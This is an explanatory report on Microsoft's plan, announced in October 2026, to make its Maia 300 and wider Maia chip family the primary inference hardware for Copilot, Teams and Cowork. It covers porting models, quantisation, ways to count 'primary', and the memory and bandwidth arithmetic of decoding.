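# Microsoft's plan to run Copilot, Teams and Cowork mainly on its own Maia chips

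## What Microsoft announced in October 2026

Maia is a family of chips that Microsoft designs for running AI models in its own data centres. On 12 October 2026 the company presented Maia 300, the third chip in the family, which is to go into service in 2027. It also announced that from 2027 it plans to install Maia chips on a "multi-gigawatt" scale and make them the primary inference system for its own products and services, meaning the main hardware used to generate answers in software such as the Copilot assistant. Most AI today runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which Microsoft buys from outside suppliers such as Nvidia and AMD.

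Microsoft unveiled the chip in San Jose at the OCP Global Summit, a conference on data-centre hardware. Scott Guthrie, the executive vice president in charge of cloud and AI, set out the plan in a blog post titled "Microsoft to expand Azure Maia system to multi-gigawatt deployments". He wrote that the day "marks a new phase for Microsoft's AI infrastructure", a line quoted in AFP's report for The Straits Times, *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026). Two other Microsoft executives, Borkar and Dighe (2026), published a technical companion piece the same day, *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*. They present the chip as a step towards making advanced AI "more accessible, affordable, and useful".

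### Inference, accelerators and the three products

A language model, the kind of AI behind Copilot, is a very large collection of numbers. During training, engineers run huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjust those numbers until its predictions are good. Inference is the finished model answering a user's request. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text about as long as a word or part of one. It writes its reply one token at a time and does a new round of arithmetic for each, so a long reply takes more computing than a short one. Once a model has been trained, inference goes on for as long as people use the product.

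An accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic. GPUs are general-purpose accelerators, which a buyer can use to train or run models, or rent out to customers who want to do either. Nvidia has held almost all of the market for training chips, according to The Straits Times, but there is more competition in inference, for which Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google are all releasing new products. Maia chips are also accelerators, but Microsoft does not sell them. It keeps them in the data centres of Azure, its cloud computing business, which rents computing power to other companies and also runs Microsoft's own services. The October promise applies to those services and does not cover what Azure's customers choose to rent.

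The plan involves three products. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside office programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook, where it drafts text, summarises mail and answers questions from a company's own files. (Microsoft also uses the Copilot name for other products, such as GitHub Copilot for programmers.) Teams is a program for workplace chat and video meetings, and its AI features include written summaries of meetings. Cowork is an agent, meaning software that carries out a task in several steps on its own. The user gives it a whole assignment, and it uses files, mail and calendar to complete it.

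Copilot, Teams and Cowork make different demands on the hardware. A question to Copilot may need one short reply. A meeting summary requires the model to read a long transcript and write a fairly short output. An agent calls the model at every step, and much of the text the model writes along the way never reaches the user. If agents become popular, the amount of inference can grow much faster than the number of people using the software.

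### How firm the promise is for each product

Microsoft's commitment covers its products and services in general, and reporters have named specific ones. *Microsoft makes ‘biggest bet yet’ on its own silicon* (Bishop, 2026) names Copilot and refers to the rest as "other products". The Straits Times mentions Teams and Copilot together when reporting an efficiency figure that Microsoft gave for Maia 200, the chip already in service. The headline of *Microsoft unveils Maia 300, its most powerful AI chip yet* (Moore, 2026) also includes Cowork, but suggests only that the new chip "might" make the three products better to use.

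The link between Maia and Copilot is solid, since Maia hardware already does some of Copilot's work, and the link to Teams is nearly as strong. The case for Cowork depends more on the intended uses of Maia 300. *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative* (McCallion, 2026) quotes Guthrie's post, which lists "sustained, multi-step agentic tasks" among the workloads the chip should support. That fairly describes what Cowork does, so Microsoft probably intends to move Cowork to Maia. However, there is no date for Cowork, and a general statement about "products and services" is weaker evidence than a date for a named product.

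Several accounts use the word "primary" in nearly the same phrase, which suggests that the wording is Microsoft's own. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) says the Maia family will become the "primary inference system" for Microsoft's products. Deutscher (2026), in *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*, writes that it will become the primary source of inference capacity "over time", which means the change is gradual and only begins in 2027. Bishop makes a stronger claim, that the chips will handle "most of the AI work" behind Copilot and the other products.

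Maia could be Microsoft's "primary" system without running "most" of its inference. If Microsoft ran 40% of its inference on Maia, 35% on Nvidia's GPUs and 25% on AMD's, Maia would be the primary system in the ordinary sense of the word, but 60% of the inference would run on other chips. Microsoft has not published a percentage that would show whether it means "most" or only "primary".

Microsoft also hasn't said which measure it would use, and it gave no figure for Maia's share of requests, computing power or spending. These shares could differ enormously. Suppose 60 of every 100 requests are short questions that run on Maia, and the other 40 are agent tasks that run on GPUs and use twenty times as many tokens each. Maia would then handle 60% of the requests but about 7% of the tokens. Microsoft could truthfully call Maia the primary system based on requests, while a critic could dispute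 that because GPUs process most of the tokens. Without a stated measure, outsiders would have trouble telling in 2028 whether Microsoft had kept its word.

### One chip or the whole family

The reports also disagree about which chips will reach multi-gigawatt scale. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and The Straits Times compares several gigawatts to roughly the output of several large nuclear reactors. The Straits Times and InfoQ attribute both the scale and the leading role to Maia chips as a family. But Reuters' *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026) reports "multi-gigawatt deployments" of Maia 300 in particular, starting in 2027. It is also the only account to report that Microsoft plans to deploy potentially more than a million of the new chips that year to support its internal AI services. Kanchwala (2026), in *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Chip*, attributes the primary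 role to the new chip but the gigawatts to Azure's Maia deployments generally.

The evidence better supports reading "Maia" as the whole chip family. The title of Guthrie's post refers to expanding the "Azure Maia system", with no number after the name. In the post, he calls the "multigenerational" Maia programme a foundational part of the company's AI strategy. McCallion interprets him as announcing both a broad rollout of Maia 200 and a significant expansion with Maia 300 after it.

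Reuters may still be close to right about where the electricity will go. By its figures, a rack, the cabinet that holds 96 Maia 300 chips, uses about 167 kilowatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts per chip. A million chips would then draw about 1.7 gigawatts, before counting cooling and the building's other needs, and two gigawatts would take about 1.15 million chips. "Potentially more than a million" chips is therefore similar in scale to "multi-gigawatt". If Microsoft installs that many, Maia 300 alone would bring the Maia family most of the way to two gigawatts.

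The choice of reading matters more if Maia 300 is late. On the family reading, Maia 200 chips count towards the total, so Microsoft could still start on its promise in 2027 with hardware that already works. On the narrower reading, it would have to wait for Maia 300. That chip was still some way from service in October 2026: the picture at the head of the post by Borkar and Dighe has "prototype chip" in its file name. The word "potentially" also makes the million more a hoped-for maximum than an order, and neither number comes with a date in 2027 by which the chips should be running.

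Reporters also added claims about Nvidia. Several headlines present the plan as an escape from the supplier, and McCallion writes of Microsoft weaning itself off Nvidia's chips. She later notes that Guthrie's post does not state this explicitly and that the shift concerns "at least" some of the company's AI systems. The Straits Times says only that the move could reduce Microsoft's reliance on Nvidia. The plan does more or less guarantee Nvidia a smaller share in Microsoft's own products, but Microsoft would not necessarily buy less from Nvidia, because total demand may grow faster than Maia's part of it.

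### From Maia 100 to Maia 300

Microsoft had wanted its own AI chips for at least three years before the October announcement. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, unveiled the first, Maia 100, in November 2023. Hetzner (2023) reports in *Satya Nadella instructed Microsoft to design its own silicon chip* that Nadella himself had told the company to design its own silicon. Hetzner already saw the chip as a possible end to Nvidia's "stranglehold" on the market.

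Microsoft's plans for the chip were more modest at the time. It said that Maia 100 would start to arrive in its data centres early in 2024, at first for services such as Copilot and the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Azure customers use OpenAI's models. The new chips would "join an expanding range of products from industry partners". Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft Unveils Custom-Designed Data Center AI Chips, Racks and Liquid Cooling* quotes Guthrie's reasons: to improve performance, to "diversify our supply chain" and to give customers a choice of infrastructure. These statements describe adding a supplier, and none of them requires the new one to become the largest.

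Microsoft designed Maia 100 for both training and inference, whereas the 2026 plan covers only inference. This narrower scope probably makes the plan's larger ambition easier to achieve. An inference chip does not have to match Nvidia's GPUs at everything they do, and Microsoft controls both the products that send the requests and the data centres that process them.

Microsoft's ambition had grown by October 2025. An interviewer asked Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, that month whether the long-term plan was to have mainly Microsoft chips in the company's data centres, and he answered "Absolutely", CNBC reported. The October 2026 plan is narrower and covers only inference for Microsoft's own products.

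In June 2025, however, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Maia 100's successor was at least six months late and that mass production would slip from 2025 into 2026. Reuters relayed the report. HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerators To Boost Cloud AI Independence* identifies that chip, code-named Braga, as the one Microsoft later launched as Maia 200.

Microsoft launched Maia 200 on 26 January 2026. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) reported that the first chips were on their way to data centres in Iowa, with the Phoenix area next, and that it was unclear when Azure customers would be able to use servers running on them. In *Maia 200*, Guthrie invited outside developers, start-ups and academics to try a package of software tools that included a simulator of the chip and a calculator for the cost of running a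 model on it. He also called Maia 200 the most efficient inference system Microsoft had ever deployed, a comparison that covers only the equipment the company had installed by then, including Nvidia's.

Microsoft was already designing Maia 300 at that point. Its deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also gives it access to OpenAI's early chip designs as a fallback if its own effort falters, The Edge Singapore reported. According to the same article, Microsoft, like Google and Amazon, looked for alternatives to Nvidia's newest chips because they were expensive and in short supply.

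The dates make 2027 look ambitious but possible. About two years passed between the first deliveries of Maia 100, due early in 2024, and those of Maia 200. Maia 300 would have to follow within one to two years, depending on the month in 2027, and in far larger numbers than Microsoft has reported for either earlier chip. The Maia line has already slipped by six months once. If Maia 300 were due in mid-2027, another six-month delay would push the first racks to the end of the year, and Microsoft could not deploy the million chips in 2027.

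Microsoft is starting from a better position than in 2023, when it announced Maia 100 with no earlier AI chip of its own in service. By October 2026, Maia 200 was running in the United States, Europe and Australia and already handling part of Microsoft 365 Copilot's work.

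## Which products and models can run on Maia

Copilot calls a model that runs on an accelerator. Microsoft can therefore move Copilot, Teams and Cowork to Maia only as far as it can move the models they call.

### From a Teams meeting to a chip

When someone asks Teams to summarize an hour-long meeting, a speech-recognition model has already transcribed the recording. At 150 spoken words a minute, the transcript has 9,000 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens. Teams adds instructions, such as to list the decisions and who agreed to do what, and sends the transcript and instructions to a language model as a prompt. The summary might be 500 tokens long.

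Teams, or a routing service behind it, picks the model. Summarising a meeting is fairly routine, so a small, cheap model may be good enough, while a harder question could go to a larger one. The request specifies a model but no chip. A cloud company keeps many copies of a popular model loaded, each on its own group of accelerators, and a scheduler sends the request to a copy with spare capacity. If some copies are on Maia chips and others on GPUs, the scheduler's choice determines which company's chips produce the summary.

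In *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*, Microsoft's technical guide to the chip, Dighe and Levin (2026) explain that Azure uses the same tools to schedule and monitor models on Maia 200 as on its GPUs. Azure's operators can choose between Maia 200 and GPUs based on cost, speed or spare capacity without rewriting the software that routes traffic.

A person in a Teams meeting is unlikely to notice whether the meeting summary came from a Maia chip or another kind. Both run the same model and send Teams ordinary text. The chips round numbers slightly differently, which can occasionally change a word, but most assistants choose their words with some randomness, so two summaries from the same chip would also differ. A user might notice a change in speed, but a busy data centre could also cause that.

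Microsoft wants the hardware to be invisible to customers. Andrew Wall, the general manager of Azure Maia, says in Techzine's *Microsoft’s Azure Maia chief on the complex future of AI compute* that organisations won't often think about running on Maia 200, because Azure's software picks suitable hardware for each job. Frontier's *Microsoft Maia 300 Shifts AI Competition to Integrated Inference* (2026) advises business customers to judge such a service by its cost, speed and reliability, since they neither choose nor rent the chip. Outsiders can't measure Maia's share themselves, because only Microsoft's records show which chip handled a request.

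### What Maia 200 runs now

In January 2026, Microsoft planned for Maia 200 to run models from its Superintelligence team, which trains the MAI models. It also planned for the chip to support Microsoft 365 Copilot and Foundry, a service businesses use to build their own software on AI models. Dighe and Levin named one outside model for the chip, OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

By October Microsoft was using the chip on three continents and, according to The Straits Times, running models from OpenAI, MAI models and leading open-source models, which anyone can download, on it. Chiappetta (2026), in *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster*, gives a similar list but describes the Copilot work as "limited". Copilot could therefore use Maia every day and still send most of its requests to GPUs.

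Foundry has taken longer. Peddie (2026) reported in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* on 13 October that Microsoft had scheduled Foundry and GitHub Copilot to follow by the end of the year. Microsoft named Foundry at the chip's launch in January but gave no date, so it hasn't missed one. Still, up to eleven months will have passed between the launch and Foundry's use of the chip. If Maia 300 takes as long to spread between products, many of its gains will come in 2028.

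It is unconfirmed whether Foundry or GitHub Copilot had moved to Maia by early December. GitHub added two new MAI models to GitHub Copilot on 17 November (GitHub, 2026), but it could serve them from GPUs.

It is also unclear whether Foundry counts as one of Microsoft's "own" products. Microsoft runs the service, but outside businesses choose the models and send the requests. If Microsoft counts Foundry towards its goal, those businesses' choices will strongly affect how much of the work can go to Maia.

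### What it takes to move a model

A trained model's numbers are easy to copy to another machine, but the programs that do the arithmetic are harder to move because engineers tune them for a particular kind of chip. Adapting a model and its programs to new hardware is called porting.

The work usually begins in PyTorch, a programming framework in which developers describe a model as a series of mathematical operations. Most PyTorch code does not depend on the chip. A compiler translates it into instructions for the hardware, and small programs called kernels do the heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. A kernel compiled for an Nvidia GPU will not run on Maia, so Microsoft needs a Maia version.

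Dighe and Levin describe several ways to get a kernel for Maia. Engineers can take a ready-made one from Microsoft's library, or write one in Triton, a kernel language that also works on GPUs, and let Microsoft's compiler translate it. For the most demanding work, they can use Microsoft's own Nested Parallel Language (NPL), which takes longer than Triton but can get close to the chip's full speed because it lets them control where each piece of data sits and when it moves.

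Control over data matters so much because software has to decide what goes into Maia 200's 272 megabytes of very fast memory, which sits among the chip's computing circuits. Many processors fill such memory automatically. The kernel for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, should keep as much of its working data as possible in the fast memory, because using the larger memory beside the chip takes extra time and power. A poorly tuned kernel can still produce correct answers, but slowly enough to erase the savings that justified the move.

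Microsoft had the main parts of this software before Maia 200 existed. Xu and Ramakrishnan (2024) presented Maia 100 at the Hot Chips conference and showed a PyTorch connection, a Triton compiler, prebuilt kernels and tools for converting and checking models. They said one aim was to put models into the Azure OpenAI Service quickly.

#### Fewer bits per number

Engineers also convert the model to low-precision numbers, a step called quantisation. Developers commonly store a trained model with 16 bits per number, but Maia 200 is fastest with 4-bit numbers. By Dighe and Levin's figures, its peak rate for arithmetic with 4-bit numbers is twice its rate with 8-bit numbers and eight times its rate with the 16-bit format BF16, so Microsoft has a strong reason to convert.

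Four bits allow only sixteen combinations. In the usual 4-bit format, the available sizes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Software gives each group of numbers a shared scale so that this short list can cover a wider range. Suppose a group contains 0.11, −0.32, 0.47 and 0.60, and the scale is 0.1. Dividing by the scale gives 1.1, −3.2, 4.7 and 6, and the nearest available values are 1, −3, 4 and 6. The chip then works with 0.1, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, so 0.47 has lost about 15% of its value.

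A model stored at 4 bits per number takes up a quarter of the space it needs at 16 bits. Maia 200 has 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough for about 108 billion numbers at 16 bits or 432 billion at 4 bits, with no room left for users' conversations. A model with a trillion numbers needs 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits, and so at least three chips, although Microsoft said in January that a single chip "can effortlessly run today's largest AI models". Such a model can still run on Maia 200, because Microsoft links the chips directly in groups of four and can spread a model over more than one group.

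#### Checking the answers

Small rounding errors may have no visible effect or may spoil an occasional answer. Engineers therefore need to run the same tasks on the original and converted models and compare the results. Where quality drops, they can keep the sensitive parts of the model at higher precision, which Maia 200 supports. Dighe and Levin cite industry results as evidence that 4-bit formats can preserve accuracy, and their toolkit includes validation software. But they publish no before-and-after scores for GPT-5.2 or any other model, so outsiders cannot verify the quality of the converted models.

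Agents need stricter tests than chat because they make many model calls per task. If conversion caused one additional serious mistake in every 1,000 calls, someone asking a single question would almost never see one. But an agent that makes 50 calls per task would make at least one such mistake in about 5% of its tasks, assuming the mistakes were independent and the agent didn't catch them. A model that passes its tests for meeting summaries could therefore still be unfit for Cowork.

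#### A job that keeps coming back

Microsoft has to repeat much of this work as models change. GPT-5.2 was among OpenAI's latest models when Maia 200 launched in January, and by November Microsoft was comparing its own models with GPT-6.1 Sol. A new model with a familiar design may need only conversion and testing, but one with a new kind of attention may also need new kernels. Microsoft will probably also have to maintain each important model on both Maia 200 and Maia 300. Peddie reports that the two chips arrange their memory differently, and Wall expects Maia 200 to remain useful for four or five years.

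The designers also had to guess what future models would need, because chips generally take 18 to 36 months to go from first design to rollout, according to Techzine. So Wall's team designed Maia 200 as a compromise between a general-purpose GPU and a highly specialised inference chip. It speeds up the operations that language models are known to use but is flexible enough to handle others. Next year's models are therefore more likely to run on the chip, though perhaps less efficiently than on hardware designed around them.

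Nvidia's greatest protection against rival chips has been its CUDA software, for which developers have written kernels for many years. According to Techzine, no competitor has built anything comparable, and promising hardware has failed before because of this gap. The gap should hurt Microsoft less because Copilot and Teams can send enormous amounts of traffic through a handful of models, which makes months of engineering on each one worthwhile. Foundry is harder to run on Maia because a service for outside developers needs many models, including some that few customers use.

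### Cowork and Claude

Porting also requires access to the model. Microsoft controls the MAI models, and anyone can download an open-source one. The owner of another company's closed model has to port it or let Microsoft's engineers work with it.

Closed models matter particularly for Cowork because Microsoft developed it with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Microsoft also offers Claude inside Microsoft 365 Copilot. These facts don't show how Cowork divides its work among models in late 2026, or which chips handle calls to Claude.

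The evidence that Cowork runs on Maia is mixed. Chiappetta includes Cowork in Microsoft's comparison of Maia 200 with leading GPUs, but The Straits Times does not. If Chiappetta is right, Microsoft has at least measured some of Cowork's features on the chip, though this does not prove that the chip handles Cowork's daily traffic.

The Straits Times does not mention Claude in its account of what Maia 200 runs, and Claude belongs to none of the groups it lists. Claude may still run on Maia, since a short news report can leave things out. But the fact that Maia runs Copilot does not establish that it runs every model Copilot offers.

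An agent can also use several models for one task. For example, Cowork might use Claude to plan the task and check the result, and a cheaper model to read the files and draft the text. If only the cheaper model has a Maia version, the task runs partly on Maia and partly on other chips. Microsoft could truthfully say that Cowork uses Maia whether the chip did 80% of the work or 10%.

### Seven new models from Microsoft

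Microsoft released seven MAI models at its annual Ignite conference on 17 November 2026. These add to the work it can run on Maia without asking another AI developer. gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026) interprets the release as a move away from relying solely on outside model suppliers, and notes that having its own coding model gives Microsoft more control over the cost and speed of GitHub Copilot.

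The two models for GitHub Copilot are MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash. GitHub recommends the larger model for difficult debugging and changes that affect many files, and Flash for explanations and routine fixes. Other models in the release cover cybersecurity (MAI Cyber 2 Flash), image generation (MAI Image 2.7), spoken conversation (MAI Realtime 1) and decision-making (MAI Decision 1.1).

Microsoft is selling its MAI models largely on price. According to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. The company also says it delivers 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. These are Microsoft's own comparisons, and an average can hide large differences between tasks. Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, points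 to a "cliff" in the model's results on SWE-Atlas, another coding test.

The low prices may not come from Maia. A smaller model is cheaper to run on any hardware, and Microsoft could also accept a thin profit to win customers. Aleinikov's headline pairs MAI Code 2 with Maia 200 as parts of Microsoft's own AI stack, but that is a blogger's framing and does not establish which chip serves the model. The best-supported link is the general one from October, that Maia 200 runs MAI models. Maia is therefore likely to run at least some of the November models, most obviously the coding models once GitHub Copilot moves to the chip.

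### When the customer picks the model

GitHub Copilot lets programmers choose a model from a menu. If they choose one without a Maia version, the work runs on other hardware, however many Maia chips Microsoft has installed. Suppose such models process 30% of a product's tokens. Maia's share then cannot exceed 70%, and if Microsoft has enough Maia chips for four fifths of the remaining work, the share is 56%. If customers' choices raised the 30% to 50%, the same four fifths would give Maia only 40%.

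Microsoft can influence which models customers use. It decides which model a new user gets by default, and many people never change the setting. It can also charge less for models that cost less to serve, or offer to choose a model for the customer. *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models* (Smith, 2026) describes such a strategy for programmers, combining cheaper models suited to particular tasks with automatic routing that picks a model for each job. If the router sends routine work to MAI Code 2 Flash, Microsoft controls both the model and the chip it runs on.

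But a company that finds Claude better at its hardest work will probably keep choosing it, and a router that saves money by giving worse answers will drive customers back to choosing models from the menu. So even if Microsoft builds enough chips, Maia's share will depend partly on how good the MAI models are and on whether OpenAI's newest models run on the chip soon after release.

### Ways to count "primary"

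Microsoft has not specified how it measures "primary", so the differences between the possible measures matter. A hypothetical day with 1,000 requests can be used to compare several of them, including model calls and electricity.

On this day, people ask Copilot 900 short questions. Each takes 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 300 and reads the rest. They also request 80 meeting summaries, each taking 12,500 tokens, of which the model writes 500. The other 20 requests are assignments for an agent, which calls a model 40 times per assignment. The model reads 9,500 tokens and writes 500 in each call, so one assignment takes 400,000 tokens. The agent's model is larger and needs three times as much electricity per token. In this simplified example, Maia chips and GPUs use the same amount of electricity for the same work.

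The table shows Maia's share if it handles the questions and summaries while GPUs handle the agent's work, and its share if the two swap roles.

| What is counted | Maia handles questions and summaries | Maia handles agent tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users' requests | 98% | 2% |
| Calls to a model | 55% | 45% |
| Tokens written | 44% | 56% |
| All tokens, read and written | 26% | 74% |
| Electricity used | 10% | 90% |

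If Maia ran only the short requests, it could handle 98% of all requests while using only a tenth of the electricity. Running only the agent tasks would give it most of the computing but just 2% of requests. This second arrangement is a realistic possibility if Cowork's models can move to Maia, because Microsoft designed Maia 300 partly for agents.

Even a promise about tokens would have to define which tokens count. Maia's share in the first arrangement is 44% if Microsoft counts only output tokens, and 26% if it also counts input tokens. A provider can store the results of processing a long document and reuse them for the next call, so Microsoft would also have to decide whether to count those tokens again.

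Electricity use is a better guide to the amount of computing, because it reflects the size of the model as well as the length of the text. However, it understates the share of work done by more efficient chips, which use less power for the same work. Installed power, which is what "multi-gigawatt" describes, also counts an idle data centre as much as a busy one.

Investors who want to know how much Microsoft still depends on its suppliers would naturally look at spending. Spending would tend to understate Maia's share of the work, because the price of a GPU includes the supplier's profit, while Microsoft pays roughly what its own chips cost to design and make. Microsoft might run most of its inference on Maia and still spend more on GPUs, particularly if it keeps buying them for training and for Azure's customers.

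The share of each product's tokens generated on Maia would be the most useful figure for checking the October promise. Microsoft already advertises its hardware by the number of tokens it can produce, so it presumably has the data. A breakdown by product would also show whether Cowork had moved to Maia along with Copilot and Teams, which a company-wide total could hide.

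## How a Maia 300 rack answers a request

A language model answers a request by first processing the whole prompt (prefill), then writing the reply one token at a time (decode). The two phases put very different loads on a chip, and most of what Maia 300 adds to Maia 200 helps with decode.

### From prompt to reply

In the Teams example, the prompt has about 12,000 tokens, most of them from the meeting transcript, and the summary has 500. The model that writes the summary has dozens of layers, each with its own tables of weights, the numbers learned in training. The weights are stored in stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the computing dies. For each layer, the chip fetches the weights from HBM and multiplies the tokens by them.

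During prefill the entire prompt is available, so the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for thousands of tokens. The multiplications take much longer than the fetching, so the speed of the arithmetic circuits usually determines how long prefill takes. At the end of prefill the model produces the first token of the summary.

Decode cannot process tokens in bulk like this, because the model must generate each token before it can generate the next. For each of the other 499 tokens, the chip fetches the weights again and uses each one only once for this summary. The arithmetic circuits finish quickly and then sit idle until more data arrives, so the speed of decode usually depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read from HBM.

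A user experiences prefill as the wait before the first word and decode as the speed at which the text appears. *Maia 200: A Software Defined Dataflow System for Large-scale AI Acceleration* (Xu, Heddes and colleagues, 2026), which describes Microsoft's previous chip, gives example targets of 0.3 to 4 seconds for the first token and 20 to 30 milliseconds for each later one. At 25 milliseconds per token, the meeting summary takes about 12 seconds to write, and few people read faster than that. Faster decode matters more for Cowork than for a chat window, because an agent that makes 40 calls of 500 tokens each would spend more than eight minutes writing, mostly text that nobody reads.

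### Why long documents and agents need so much memory

During decode, the chip has to read the key-value state as well as the weights. When the model processes a token, each layer computes a key and a value for it, both lists of numbers. The key is used to measure how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value holds the information it contributes. To generate the next token, the model compares the current token with the keys of all the earlier ones and combines their values, giving more weight to closer matches. Storing the keys and values avoids recomputing them, but the stored data grows with every token.

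Xu, Heddes and colleagues calculate the size of this state for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. For each token, each of the model's 28 layers stores four keys and four values, and each key or value consists of 128 two-byte numbers. That makes 2 × 28 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 57,344 bytes per token. The state for a conversation of 16,384 tokens takes up 0.94 gigabytes (GB), compared with about 14 GB for the weights. For a text of about 250,000 tokens, the state would need as much memory as the weights.

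Chips usually serve conversations in batches. Every conversation in a batch uses the same weights, so the chip can read the weights once for the whole batch. But each conversation has its own state, and the chip has to read all of these states to produce the next round of tokens. With Qwen, the states of 15 conversations of 16,384 tokens each are together as large as the model's weights. Batching therefore saves less as conversations get longer.

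Agents make long conversations common. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 5,000 more. By the 40th call, the prompt is 205,000 tokens long and its state, at Qwen's rate, takes up almost 12 GB. If the system discarded the state after each call, the model would have to process 4.3 million prompt tokens over the whole task. Keeping the state reduces that to 205,000, which saves about 95% of the prefill, but the 12 GB stays occupied even while the agent waits for a file search or a manager's approval.

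### The chip

Chiappetta reports that Microsoft describes Maia 300 as a complete redesign for long-context reasoning and delay-sensitive agent tasks. It has four computing chiplets, small dies that work together in one package. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, produces them on N2P, a version of its 2-nanometre process. Maia 200 has a single die of 26 by 33 millimetres, close to the largest that chipmaking equipment can print. Using chiplets avoids that limit and lets Microsoft reserve the expensive new process for the parts that benefit most. Peddie writes that the memory controllers and the input and output functions are on separate dies. HardverFokusz.hu's *Bemutatkozott a Microsoft Maia 300 AI-gyorsítója* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that some of the supporting dies use a 3-nanometre process.

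| | Maia 200 | Maia 300 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computing dies | 1 (3 nm) | 4 (2 nm) |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 10.1 quadrillion | 13.8 quadrillion |
| Power per chip | 750 W | 950 W |
| Accelerators per rack | 48 | 96 |
| Accelerators in the largest group | 6,144 | 12,288 |

The arithmetic and power figures for Maia 300 come from HardverFokusz.hu, a small Hungarian news site. They are probably right, because they fit Peddie's statements that computing power rises by up to 36% and bandwidth per watt roughly doubles.

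Maia 300 suits decode better than Maia 200 because bandwidth has grown far more than arithmetic capacity. At 4 bits per weight, one byte holds two weights, and each weight needs a multiplication and an addition for every token, which makes four operations per byte per token. Maia 300 can do about 770 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so it has to process about 190 tokens each time it reads the weights to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Maia 200 has to process about 360. A 12,000-token prompt is more than enough for either chip. A decode batch of 32 conversations leaves much of the arithmetic capacity unused on both, though less of it on Maia 300.

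Competitors have also moved towards more bandwidth. According to Deutscher, Maia 300 has the same memory capacity as Nvidia's flagship Rubin accelerator but about 20% less bandwidth.

The chiplets also make data placement more important. Deutscher explains that a computing chiplet can reach the nearest memory stack faster than a stack on the far side of the package. Software should therefore put weights and state close to the chiplet that will use them. As on Maia 200, data that fits in the chip's fast internal memory does not have to go to HBM.

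### One decode step

If a model uses 40 GB of weights in each decode step and serves 32 conversations with 2 GB of state each, the chip has to read 40 + 32 × 2 = 104 GB to write the next token of every conversation. That takes at least 5.8 milliseconds at Maia 300's 18 terabytes per second and 14.9 milliseconds at Maia 200's 7 terabytes per second. If the weights have 4 bits each, multiplying by them takes Maia 300 only about 0.4 milliseconds at its peak rate.

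The size of the batch changes both the total output and each user's wait:

| Conversations | Data read per step | Minimum time, Maia 200 | Minimum time, Maia 300 | Most tokens per second, Maia 300 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 42 GB | 6.0 ms | 2.3 ms | 430 |
| 32 | 104 GB | 14.9 ms | 5.8 ms | 5,500 |
| 88 | 216 GB | 30.9 ms | 12.0 ms | 7,300 |
| 124 | 288 GB | does not fit | 16.0 ms | 7,750 |

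Serving 32 conversations at once instead of one multiplies Maia 300's output by about 13, because each read of the weights serves all of them. Increasing the number from 32 to 124 adds only 40% more output and makes every user wait almost three times as long for each token.

Maia 200's memory is full at 88 conversations, and reading all of it takes 31 milliseconds, just over the 20-to-30-millisecond target. Bandwidth would therefore limit the number of conversations before memory did. Maia 300 could in theory fill its larger memory and still meet the target comfortably.

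Real chips take longer than these times because they do not reach their peak bandwidth. When Xu, Heddes and colleagues tested Maia 200 on matrix multiplications limited by memory, it reached at most 51% of peak bandwidth with 16-bit numbers and 56% with 8-bit numbers, which they attributed to the matrices being small. At 55% of peak, the step with 32 conversations would take 10.5 milliseconds on Maia 300 and 27 on Maia 200. Reading a full Maia 300 memory would take 29 milliseconds, leaving almost no slack. Maia 300 has different memory, so it may reach a higher or lower share of its peak than 55%.

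The calculation also leaves out the messages between chips, the scheduling of the next batch and the smaller operations inside each layer. Peddie reports that Maia 300 has new instructions for one of these operations, softmax, which turns the matches between tokens into proportions. The 40 GB figure may be too low for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of weights, called experts. The tokens in a large batch will go to different experts, so the chip has to read more weights than it would for a single token.

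Other omissions make the bound too pessimistic. When four chips share the work, each reads only a quarter of the data, which takes 1.4 milliseconds plus communication time. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens.

### From chip to rack

Each tray holds four accelerators, a host processor, ordinary memory, storage and cooling. Six switch chips connect the 96 accelerators in a rack. At 950 watts each, the accelerators account for about 91 of the rack's maximum 167 kilowatts, leaving nearly half for everything else. Liquid cooling removes more than 80% of the heat.

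The 96 chips have almost 28 terabytes of HBM in total. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter needs three Maia 200 chips but fits on two Maia 300 chips. Microsoft would probably still use more than two, to answer faster and leave memory for conversations.

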